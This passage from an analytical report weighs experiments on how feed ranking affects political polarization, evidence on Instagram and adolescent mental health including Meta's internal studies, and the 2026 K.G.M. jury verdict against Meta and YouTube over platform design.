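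Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The comparison helps readers judge the size of the effects but could mislead them about their importance, because the national change has lasted, while the experiment's effects were measured one day after a week of treatment. The effects on anger and sadness, which participants reported inside the feed, were no longer detectable in the final survey.

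### Ranking by what both sides value

Ranking systems can promote better posts as well as demote bad ones. Bridging-based ranking places a post high if people from groups that usually disagree would all value it. X already applies the idea to Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts.

Stray and colleagues tested a version of bridging-based ranking called Diverse Approval. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post, and the lower of the two numbers became the post's bridging score.

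| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Report on repairs after a flood | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A ranking based on the average would place these posts equally, but the bridging score ranks the second clearly higher. To qualify, a post needed at least 3 from each side. A weakness of this rule is that an accurate report that embarrasses one party may also score 1. The scores are also a model's predictions of approval, which the researchers did not systematically check against real readers.

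The experiment tested five rankings, including Diverse Approval, on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two others sorted posts by signs of constructive conversation such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A fourth replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal figure expressing doubts about immigration. The fifth added posts from 95 reliable news organizations across the political spectrum.

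Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect individually, the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The evidence is therefore stronger for constructive changes to the feed in general than for bridging in particular.

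The pooled result is also fragile. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. If none had changed and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5 percent threshold would be about 40 percent. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which slightly strengthens the evidence, but they share one control group, so an oddity in that group would affect all five. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The dropout rate was similar with and without the new rankings, so dropout probably didn't create the difference, but the results may apply mainly to unusually patient users.

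Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even people whose feeds contained extra news did not learn measurably more about it.

Participants rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or stereotype-defying posts. Adding news produced one of the largest reductions in polarization but the largest drop in experience ratings. Both rankings inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and news in late 2024 was often unpleasant to read.

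### Misjudging what other people think

A feed could also mislead people about how hostile others are, even if it doesn't change their own feelings. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues studied this on Bluesky, in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Detox for social media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, they recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats who actively used the network and assigned each to one of three feeds they had built. One ranked posts by engagement, much as X and Meta do, and another was chronological. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of politically extreme users.

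The experiment ran for eight weeks around the November 2024 election. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and by nearly 80 percent after it.

The engagement feed also made people worse at judging the network's norms. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that users of the feed overestimated how much partisans disliked the other side but underestimated how acceptable other people found toxic language. The second result counts against the simple theory that people take whatever fills their feed to be normal, since a feed full of insults should then make insults seem more acceptable.

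*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments on a simulated network with 7,295 participants, which suggest how such misjudgments could spread. Engagement ranking made moralized and emotional political posts look more common than they were, and people who overestimated how common they were also said they would post more of them. A bridging algorithm reduced these posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were, so someone who sees only what both parties like may think the country is more harmonious than it is.

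The Bluesky experiment allows a cleaner comparison than the other experiments because Brady's team wrote all three rankings. But their engagement feed only imitates those of X and Meta. It lacks the companies' data and years of tuning, and people on Bluesky had not spent years learning to write posts that it would rank highly. The experiment is good evidence about what ranking by engagement tends to promote, but weaker evidence about how much any particular company's feed promotes it.

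### Why the results differ

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Brady's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | X | X | Facebook, Reddit, X | Bluesky |
| Participants | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 | 2,000 |
| What changed | Ranked or chronological feed | Hostile posts moved down or up | Five rankings favouring constructive posts or news | Three custom feeds |
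| Length of treatment | 7 weeks | 7 days | Up to 6 months | 8 weeks |
| Main political result | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative with ranking on, unchanged with it off | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party | Polarization down 0.027 SD | Engagement feed made partisans seem more hostile than they were |
| Affective polarization | No detectable change | Changed with exposure | Slightly lower | Measured as perceived animosity |

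The sharpest conflict is between the two experiments run only on X. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization when people turned on X's ranked feed, and their p-values imply a margin of error of only about 0.04 SD. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that ranking raised the share of political tweets hostile to the author's opponents by about a fifth. When Piccardi and colleagues increased exposure to flagged posts by a similar proportion, warmth towards the other party fell by 2.5 points. Together, these two results suggest that the ranked feed might increase affective polarization by something like 0.1 SD.

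The results may differ partly because turning on X's ranking also brought more entertainment and less news, which could have offset the effect of more hostile posts. The outcome measures also differed. Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party, while the Gauthier index also included warmth towards one's own party and party identification. That index may be harder to move because people have often held their party loyalties for decades. In the summer of 2023, by contrast, many were still forming a view of the latest Trump indictment.

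Timing could matter too. A participant who has just spent a week with a calmer feed may answer differently from one who has had it for months and now takes it for granted. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested for months produced a smaller change than a single week on X did, though they should have produced a much larger one if effects accumulated steadily. The comparison is loose, because demoting 91 percent of hostile posts is a more targeted treatment than adding news, and participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Still, it does not support the suggestion that the 2020 experiments found little because three months was too short.

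The new results also conflict less with those earlier experiments than the headlines suggest. Their margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 SD, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.027. The new evidence is more specific about which changes might have an effect, but the average effects are still small.

None of the four experiments could measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits in that case, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they write to the new ranking. What European parties told Facebook after its 2018 switch makes this plausible, but people would also look for ways to exploit a bridging score.

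### What ranking differently would cost a platform

In their subtitle, Stray and colleagues claim less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". That is true of X, where active time rose slightly, but not of Facebook or Reddit, where it fell. On Facebook it fell by 22 seconds a day, almost 2 percent for someone who spends 20 minutes there.

This 2 percent loss is far smaller than what platforms lose by giving up ranking. The chronological feed reduced participants' time on Facebook by about a fifth in 2020, and random posts reduced time on the Indian platform that Kalra studied by 35 percent. A company could keep nearly all of its engagement while ranking somewhat differently. But 2 percent is not trivial to a company that judges changes by small movements in such metrics, and the company would also be asking its users to accept a slightly worse experience.

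The gain on X is harder to explain. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford reports that Stray said the team doesn't know why the pattern arose. Stafford speculates that X had pushed its ranking so far towards infuriating content that participants found the alternatives a relief. If so, the ranking was bad even for X's own business. But Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to pure bridging, reduced time on X, so constructive content doesn't always increase the time people spend there.

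The evidence on how removing hostility from X affects engagement is also mixed. In their 2024 draft, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published study, says that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The two accounts are partly consistent, because reshare and like rates in the draft were also lower with a less hostile feed, though not significantly, and the researchers noted that a larger study might detect a difference. A small loss of engagement would also fit the earlier experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

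Northwestern University (2026) reports that both the chronological feed and the feed that reduced the influence of extreme users gave people a positive experience on Bluesky. This result is encouraging for users, but it does not measure advertising revenue. Companies could estimate the commercial cost of such feeds much more precisely than outsiders can, because they can draw on every available post, include phone use and track whether users return a year later.

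## Instagram and adolescent mental health

Changing adults' feeds for months had no measurable effect on their well-being in the experiment by Stray and colleagues. But critics' best-known charge against Instagram is that it and similar apps have made a generation of adolescents, particularly girls, more anxious and depressed.

Ranking could harm teenagers' mental health in at least two ways. It could show harmful posts to the people most likely to dwell on them. Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media* gives the example of recommenders that promoted "corpse bride" diets of 300 calories a day to girls. It could also keep teenagers on their phones when they would otherwise be asleep. But most of the research tests what happens when people use an app more, less or not at all. This doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because an Instagram without it would still show other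 people's holidays, count likes and let strangers send messages. Few of the experiments have enrolled anyone under 18, and results for adults may not apply to teenagers.

### When and where young people's mental health worsened

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the previous year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018 (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, *Social Media and Mental Health*, 2022). Suicides and reports of suicidal thoughts and attempts also rose. On a standard questionnaire about psychological distress, Americans aged 18 to 24 scored 0.37 standard deviations worse in 2022 than in 2008 (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025).

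Reports of persistent sadness or hopelessness rose more steeply among girls than boys in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national survey of American high school students. The share of girls who reported these feelings rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, while the share of boys rose from 21 to 29 percent.

Surveys can show more depression because young people become more willing to call themselves depressed. That wouldn't raise the number of suicides, though suicide also depends on treatment and access to lethal means. Since reported depression and suicides both rose, greater openness probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

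How widespread the decline in young people's well-being appears outside the United States depends on the comparison. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018 and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. But *Executive summary* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), an overview of that year's World Happiness Report, reports that over 15 years young people became much less happy in North America and Western Europe, while elsewhere their happiness did not fall relative to that of adults, although social media was just as common.

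Both descriptions can be true. A country where people of all ages became unhappier would show a decline in the first comparison but not in the second. Even similar countries differ. Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same report, puts the fall in girls' well-being at 1.03 points in the United States and 0.40 points in the United Kingdom. Americans' heavier social media use seems to explain only a small part of this difference.

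Haidt and Rausch date the start of the decline in adolescent mental health to the early 2010s, when smartphones spread, but Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016. Its ranking could therefore have prolonged or worsened the decline, but can't have started it.

### Haidt's and Twenge's case, and the replies

The psychologist Jean Twenge pointed out that the mental health of young Americans began to diverge from that of older people at about the time young people took up social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the case against social media to a much wider public in his book *The Anxious Generation*. He and his co-author Zachary Rausch now separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents who use it today from the question of whether its spread caused the decline in adolescent mental health in the 2010s. They answer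 no to the first and yes to the second, and argue that harm on the scale they find today makes the historical claim more plausible.

Much of the evidence compares heavy and light users. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65, and about a quarter of the girls were heavy users. Depending on how much of this gap is causal, heavy use could account for between zero and 29 percent of depression among girls in the study.

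Candice Odgers, a psychologist, argued in *Nature* that depression comes first, and that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more often or in different ways. In response, Haidt and Rausch cite studies that followed the same adolescents over time. In one, with 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. In another, increases in use preceded increases in depression, and a separate analysis of the same data found that earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch concede that some other studies find influence in both directions.

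This weakens the claim that depression merely leads to scrolling, but the order of events doesn't establish a cause. A girl whose classmates bully her may first retreat to her phone and later become depressed, and the bullying would explain both. Allcott and colleagues had survey data and a randomized experiment on the same people, which is rare, so they could check the usual non-experimental estimates against the experiment. In their data, those estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

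Researchers also disagree about how strong the association is. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys of adolescents and concluded that digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which they considered "too small to warrant policy change". A 2022 review of 226 studies, led by Jeff Hancock, reported a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch answer that these averages combine different technologies, both sexes and unrelated outcomes. In Hancock's review, the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

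The two camps are partly describing the same data with different statistics. A correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2 percent of the variation in depression scores. Suppose that use and symptoms both follow bell curves and 10 percent of adolescents score above a clinical threshold. With the same correlation, 12.3 percent of adolescents whose use is one standard deviation above average would be above the threshold, compared with 7.7 percent of those one standard deviation below. The first group's risk is about 60 percent higher, which sounds far more serious than "less than 2 percent of the variation", though neither figure shows whether the use caused the symptoms.

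Narrowing the analysis to girls, social media and depression is reasonable, because that is Haidt and Twenge's main concern, but it leaves out possible benefits. Hancock's overall measure included people's social lives, and in a Pew survey 74 percent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

Critics also ask why the decline was so uneven if adolescents everywhere use the same apps. One answer is that the harm depends on what else they have in their lives. Commbox's catalogue entry for the *World Happiness Report 2026* lists findings that compare social media use with the sense of belonging at school. For girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction from low to high belonging was four times the gain from high to low social media use. In the sample of 47 countries, it was six times as large. This comparison is also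 correlational, and the two factors may not be separate. Haidt and Rausch think phones displaced time with friends and made schools lonelier.

Young people's own accounts are harder to dismiss. A quarter of the girls in Pew's survey said social media harmed their mental health. In a Harris poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, which Haidt and Rausch helped run, 34 percent wished Instagram had never existed, compared with 47 percent for TikTok and 15 percent for YouTube. All three platforms rank content by predicted behaviour, so these answers don't suggest that ranking is the main source of regret. People who know how they feel after an evening online also can't know how they would have felt after years without social media.

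Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as juries did in the trials of 2026. They argue that wrongly delaying access until 16 would do little harm, while wrongly declaring the apps safe could harm millions. This is a sensible way to choose a policy under uncertainty, provided delay really does little harm, but it doesn't make it more likely that the apps damage adolescent mental health. Readers can't simply defer to official reviews either. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources.

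### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to one American college after another. Braghieri and colleagues matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. They used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it.

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this with an increase of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25 percent. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and similar traits made them more susceptible to mental illness, and those students also received more diagnoses of depression and took more antidepressants. The effect seemed to grow the longer students were exposed to Facebook, up to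 the two and a half years the data cover.

Braghieri and colleagues think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The effects were larger for students who might feel left out because they lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which people were less likely to post about.

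The design has an advantage over experiments that pay individuals to quit, because it measures what happens when a whole community gets Facebook at once. It depends on the assumption that mental health at early and late colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. The researchers checked this in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time. They also estimate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That estimate requires much stronger assumptions, including that the effect of Facebook as it was in 2005 lasted even as the site changed substantially.

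*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friends but no content feed and no general photo sharing. If the finding is right, students' mental health suffered without any ranking. Switching Instagram to a chronological feed would then not remove the main source of harm, which is comparison with one's peers. Ranking might still make such comparisons worse by choosing the most enviable posts, but a study of a site without a feed can't show that.

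Research on the spread of fast internet points in a similar direction. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after broadband arrived, most of all among young people and women. In Italy, for instance, hospitals diagnosed more mental disorders. One American study, covering 2000 to 2008, found that mental health improved, and attributed this mainly to better local economies. Broadband brings games, pornography, news and remote work as well as social media, so these studies are even further from testing the effects of a feed.

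### Paying people to stay away

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two co-authors paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They were not typical users, since they had to use Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and be willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100.

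A much larger experiment followed in 2020, as part of the partnership between Meta and outside academics that also tested chronological feeds. Allcott and colleagues paid all participants to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for a week, then paid a random 27 percent to stay off for five more weeks, until the US presidential election. Because the control group also quit for a week, both groups knew the study was about quitting. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

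| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value after adjusting for 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Change in time on the deactivated app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Change in time on all apps | −9 minutes a day | No detectable change |

The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is less certain because it is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they examined.

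Women aged 18 to 24 may be an exception to the average result. Leaving Instagram improved their emotional state by 0.111 SD (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.18), while no other group on Instagram showed a clear effect. This is what Haidt and Twenge would predict, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The finding also can't be confidently extended to 14-year-old girls.

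People who left Instagram spent the time on TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsers and other apps rather than offline. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with its substitutes, several of which also rank by engagement. If all such feeds are about equally harmful, quitting one would do little good, and the small average effect would understate their combined harm.

Smaller trials have found larger benefits. Haidt and Rausch rely on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants, in which restricting social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and anxiety by 0.28 SD. The psychologist Chris Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an improvement of only 0.088 SD, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Critics who reanalysed his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse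 by 0.175 SD, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Averaging short and long breaks together would hide both effects. Something like withdrawal could explain why people felt worse after short breaks.

That explanation doesn't account for the gap between the pooled trials and the 2020 experiment, which lasted longer than most. In that experiment, depression fell by 0.039 SD among people who left Facebook and by a statistically insignificant 0.026 SD among those who left Instagram. The 32 trials averaged only about 173 participants each. Trials of that size often reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Participants also know whether they have quit, as Braghieri and colleagues point out, and may report the improvement they expect. But many small trials restricted several apps at once and enrolled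 younger people, so part of the difference may be real.

In one trial that Haidt and Rausch highlight, researchers asked 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 to cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell and their sleep improved. These participants were closer in age to adolescents, but most were still adults.

### Changing the feed instead of removing it

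If harm is proportional to time spent, the effect of leaving a platform gives a rough estimate of the effect of changing its ranking. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by about a fifth. A fifth of the 0.060 SD gained by leaving altogether is 0.012 SD. Researchers would need about 109,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. The calculation leaves out any effect of *what* people see, which could be larger or could work in the other direction.

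*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Warwick, tested one such change in content. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit without changing access to the sites. It hid anything that Google's Perspective software estimated at least a third of people would call toxic. The researchers measured symptoms with two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression.

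Among the 664 desktop users in the analysis, a cleaner feed worsened symptoms by 0.15 SD, although the researchers had expected that it might help. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so disruption of the feed can't easily explain the result. The deterioration was still present six weeks after the main survey.

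The researchers suspect that people lost a sense of company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big creators and institutions. The harm was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around subjects, not friends. People also became less likely to think they were better than others, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour to compare with their own.

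This surprising result comes from a fairly small sample and needs replication. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, although dropout did not differ between the groups. The 12-point rise also looks large. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, at most about 6 percent of people would cross any single threshold. The effect may have fallen mostly on people near the threshold, the scores may not follow a bell curve, or chance may have inflated the figure.

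The study did not include Instagram, so it provides little evidence about teenagers who use it. Rude political comments are also very different from videos about extreme dieting. The study matters because it separates the effects of content from those of access. Leaving Facebook slightly improved how people felt, but removing some of its most obviously unpleasant posts appears to have made them feel worse. Designers therefore can't assume that a feed with fewer bad posts will be better for the people who read it.

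### What Meta's own researchers found

Frances Haugen leaked surveys about Instagram in 2021, along with the documents on Facebook's ranking. In one survey across six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 percent said it improved them. Meta replied that the question concerned girls who already had such issues, and that on most other subjects in the research, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. In a larger internal survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users.

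Of these, the second survey comes closest to providing evidence about the feed, because its questions were about the posts people see, but it can't show what a different ranking would have selected. A girl who follows models and fitness accounts would see their posts in a chronological feed too. Meta could have compared answers from girls with ranked and unranked feeds, the kind of comparison it makes whenever it tests a new feature.

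A later survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, led by the former employee Arturo Béjar, asked about specific bad experiences. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch classify such experiences as direct harms, separate from depression. No experiment is needed to show that sexual harassment is harmful, but it comes more through messages and contact with strangers than through the ranking of posts. Haidt and Rausch's estimate of the total number of victims is also unreliable. They apply the 13 percent to the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform and arrive at 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is about 5.1 million, and most of the 39 million were outside the age group that Béjar's figure describes.

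Project Mercury was a deactivation study that Meta ran in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. It became public in November 2025 through a filing by lawyers for American school districts. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's documents recorded that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the project and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes.

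Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Morris argues in *Allegations against Meta* that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. That is a fair objection to a one-week study in which people know what they have given up, and it applies equally to the trials that Haidt and Rausch cite. But Allcott and colleagues, who took more care to limit such expectations, also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. The direction of Mercury's result is therefore believable, although press accounts of the filing don't say how many people took part or how large the effects were.

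The study tested the effects of access to Facebook, not Instagram, so it is more informative about Meta's conduct than about the effects of a feed. The filing alleges that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, even though it had a method for measuring such effects and had stopped using it. Stone called the lawyers' quotations cherry-picked, and the underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared. Haidt and Rausch have since collected 31 of Meta's internal studies on a website, which they announced in *Mountains of Evidence*.

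### A small shift among 20 million adolescents

Suppose social media worsens every adolescent's symptoms of depression by 0.05 standard deviations, close in size to the effects that Allcott and colleagues measured in adults. If symptoms are normally distributed and 10 percent of adolescents would otherwise score above a clinical threshold, the share would rise to about 10.9 percent. Among 20 million adolescents, that is about 180,000 more cases.

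In a school with 1,000 pupils, social media would raise the number of adolescents above the threshold from 100 to 109. It would account for about one in twelve cases, but nobody could tell which ones, because those pupils would have the same symptoms as the rest. The increase would also be hard to detect in a single school, because chance alone makes the number vary by nine or ten between schools of that size.

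Haidt and Rausch do a similar calculation with a larger effect. They use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which about 7.7 percent of people score below 41, a level that suggests depression. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, the pooled gain in well-being from the 32 trials, would reduce that share to about 5 percent. They conclude that if young adults cut back for two weeks, about a third of clinical depression among them could disappear. This conclusion depends heavily on which trials one trusts, since with the 2020 estimates the reduction would be about 11 percent for Facebook and 7 or 8 percent for Instagram.

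It also depends on the assumption that everyone's symptoms change by the same amount. The table shows four ways social media could worsen symptoms by an average of 0.05 SD among the same 20 million adolescents. In the second and third rows, the people affected are a random selection.

| Who is affected | Share above the threshold | Net additional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone worsens by 0.05 SD | 10.9% | 180,000 |
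| One in ten worsens by 0.5 SD | 11.2% | 230,000 |
| Half worsen by 0.3 SD, half improve by 0.2 SD | 11.6% | 320,000 |
| The half with the fewest symptoms worsen by 0.1 SD | 10.0% | 0 |

An experiment that reports only the average can't distinguish these possibilities. The third row is at least consistent with surveys in which some girls say Instagram helps them and others say it hurts them. In that scenario, Instagram would cause about 630,000 cases of illness and prevent about 310,000, and a ban would reverse both effects. The last row describes a mild loss of happiness that causes no illness.

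Sceptics such as Odgers dispute an earlier step, that social media shifts anyone's score at all. If depressed adolescents simply use their phones more, the same correlations could appear without social media causing any additional cases. Haidt and Rausch argue, on the other side, that experiments on individuals miss the effect of whole friendship groups moving online, which leaves even a teenager who quits with fewer friends to meet. They also think that puberty makes adolescents more vulnerable than the adults in most trials. Both points are plausible and could mean that the true effect is considerably larger than 0.05 SD, but neither provides an alternative estimate.

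The 0.05 SD in the example comes from experiments that compared having an app with not having it. No comparable experiment has assigned adolescents to ranked and unranked versions of Instagram, so there is no starting figure for the effect of ranking. A court can avoid part of this difficulty because it has to decide only what happened to one plaintiff, whose history it can examine in detail.

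## Trials, settlements and regulatory action over feed design

In the autumn of 2026, about 9,800 injury cases were pending in American courts against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, including some 2,000 from school districts. Morris cites this count from Bloomberg in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. The plaintiffs say social media gave young people anxiety, depression or eating disorders. They sue over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and ranking, and rarely over particular posts.

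### Why the suits target features

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. A girl who stops eating after watching videos about extreme diets therefore can't easily sue Instagram over the videos. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), lawyers in the first case to reach a jury avoided this obstacle by focusing on design. Whatever the posts show, infinite scroll loads more before the user reaches the end, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap.

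Ranking is harder to classify because it is the company's own software but selects other people's posts, much as an editor does. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover it. An appeals court in New York had taken roughly the opposite view of Facebook's recommendations in 2019. The Supreme Court complicated the question in 2024 by treating some curation of feeds as expression protected by the First Amendment. It left open whether that protection extends to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

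The two judges overseeing most of the youth cases also ruled differently on which design claims could proceed. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, allowed negligence claims over addictive design. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over several features, including endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, weak age checks and the failure to warn users. Plaintiffs therefore find it hardest to put ranking, the feature critics blame most, before a jury on its own.

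### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The first jury heard the case of a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M. It was a bellwether trial, held first to guide the settlement of many similar lawsuits. She said she had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, had become addicted as a child, and that the addiction had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

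K.G.M.'s lawyers called Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, to explain how an app could cause compulsive use and why children are especially vulnerable. A therapist who had treated K.G.M. in 2019 said her sense of herself was closely linked to her life on the apps. The lawyers also used internal documents and questioned Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, who now heads Instagram. Mosseri accepted that people can use the app to a problematic degree but distinguished this from clinical addiction. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder, though a habit can harm someone without being listed there.

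Meta argued that K.G.M.'s illness had another cause, pointing to her medical records and turbulent home life, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube disputed that she had enough exposure to its service to cause her illness, saying its data showed that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. It also argued that it was a video service closer to television than to social media.

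Kuhl told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. had seen. That instruction follows from Section 230, but it is hard to apply to this kind of injury. If a girl feels ugly after an hour of photographs of models, the hour may be due to the design, while the feeling depends on the photographs. For each company, the jurors then had to decide:

- whether it had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.;
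- whether it knew or should have known that the platform was dangerous to minors and failed to give an adequate warning, and whether that failure was also a substantial factor;
- whether it had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which California requires for punitive damages.

On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found against both companies on every point. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

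Both companies asked Kuhl for a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed six days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A notice contains no arguments, but their lawyers had objected throughout the trial that the evidence strayed into content, so Section 230 will presumably be central. If the appeal court decides that the jury should not have heard about some of the features, it could overturn the verdict without deciding whether those features harm children.

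### What "negligent" and "substantial factor" mean

A company is negligent if it fails to take as much care as a reasonably careful company would in the same situation. K.G.M. did not have to show that Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt her, or that they alone caused her illness. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor in causing harm as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, and it ordinarily does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

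That last condition is a counterfactual like the one a scientist needs, but the jurors could leave it vague. A negligence claim should compare what happened to the girl with what would have happened if reasonably careful companies had built the Instagram and YouTube she used. Those versions might have ended the feed at some point, blocked use at night, ranked content differently, or done all three. The verdict doesn't identify which change would have prevented her harm, so a designer trying to comply would have to guess which changes to make.

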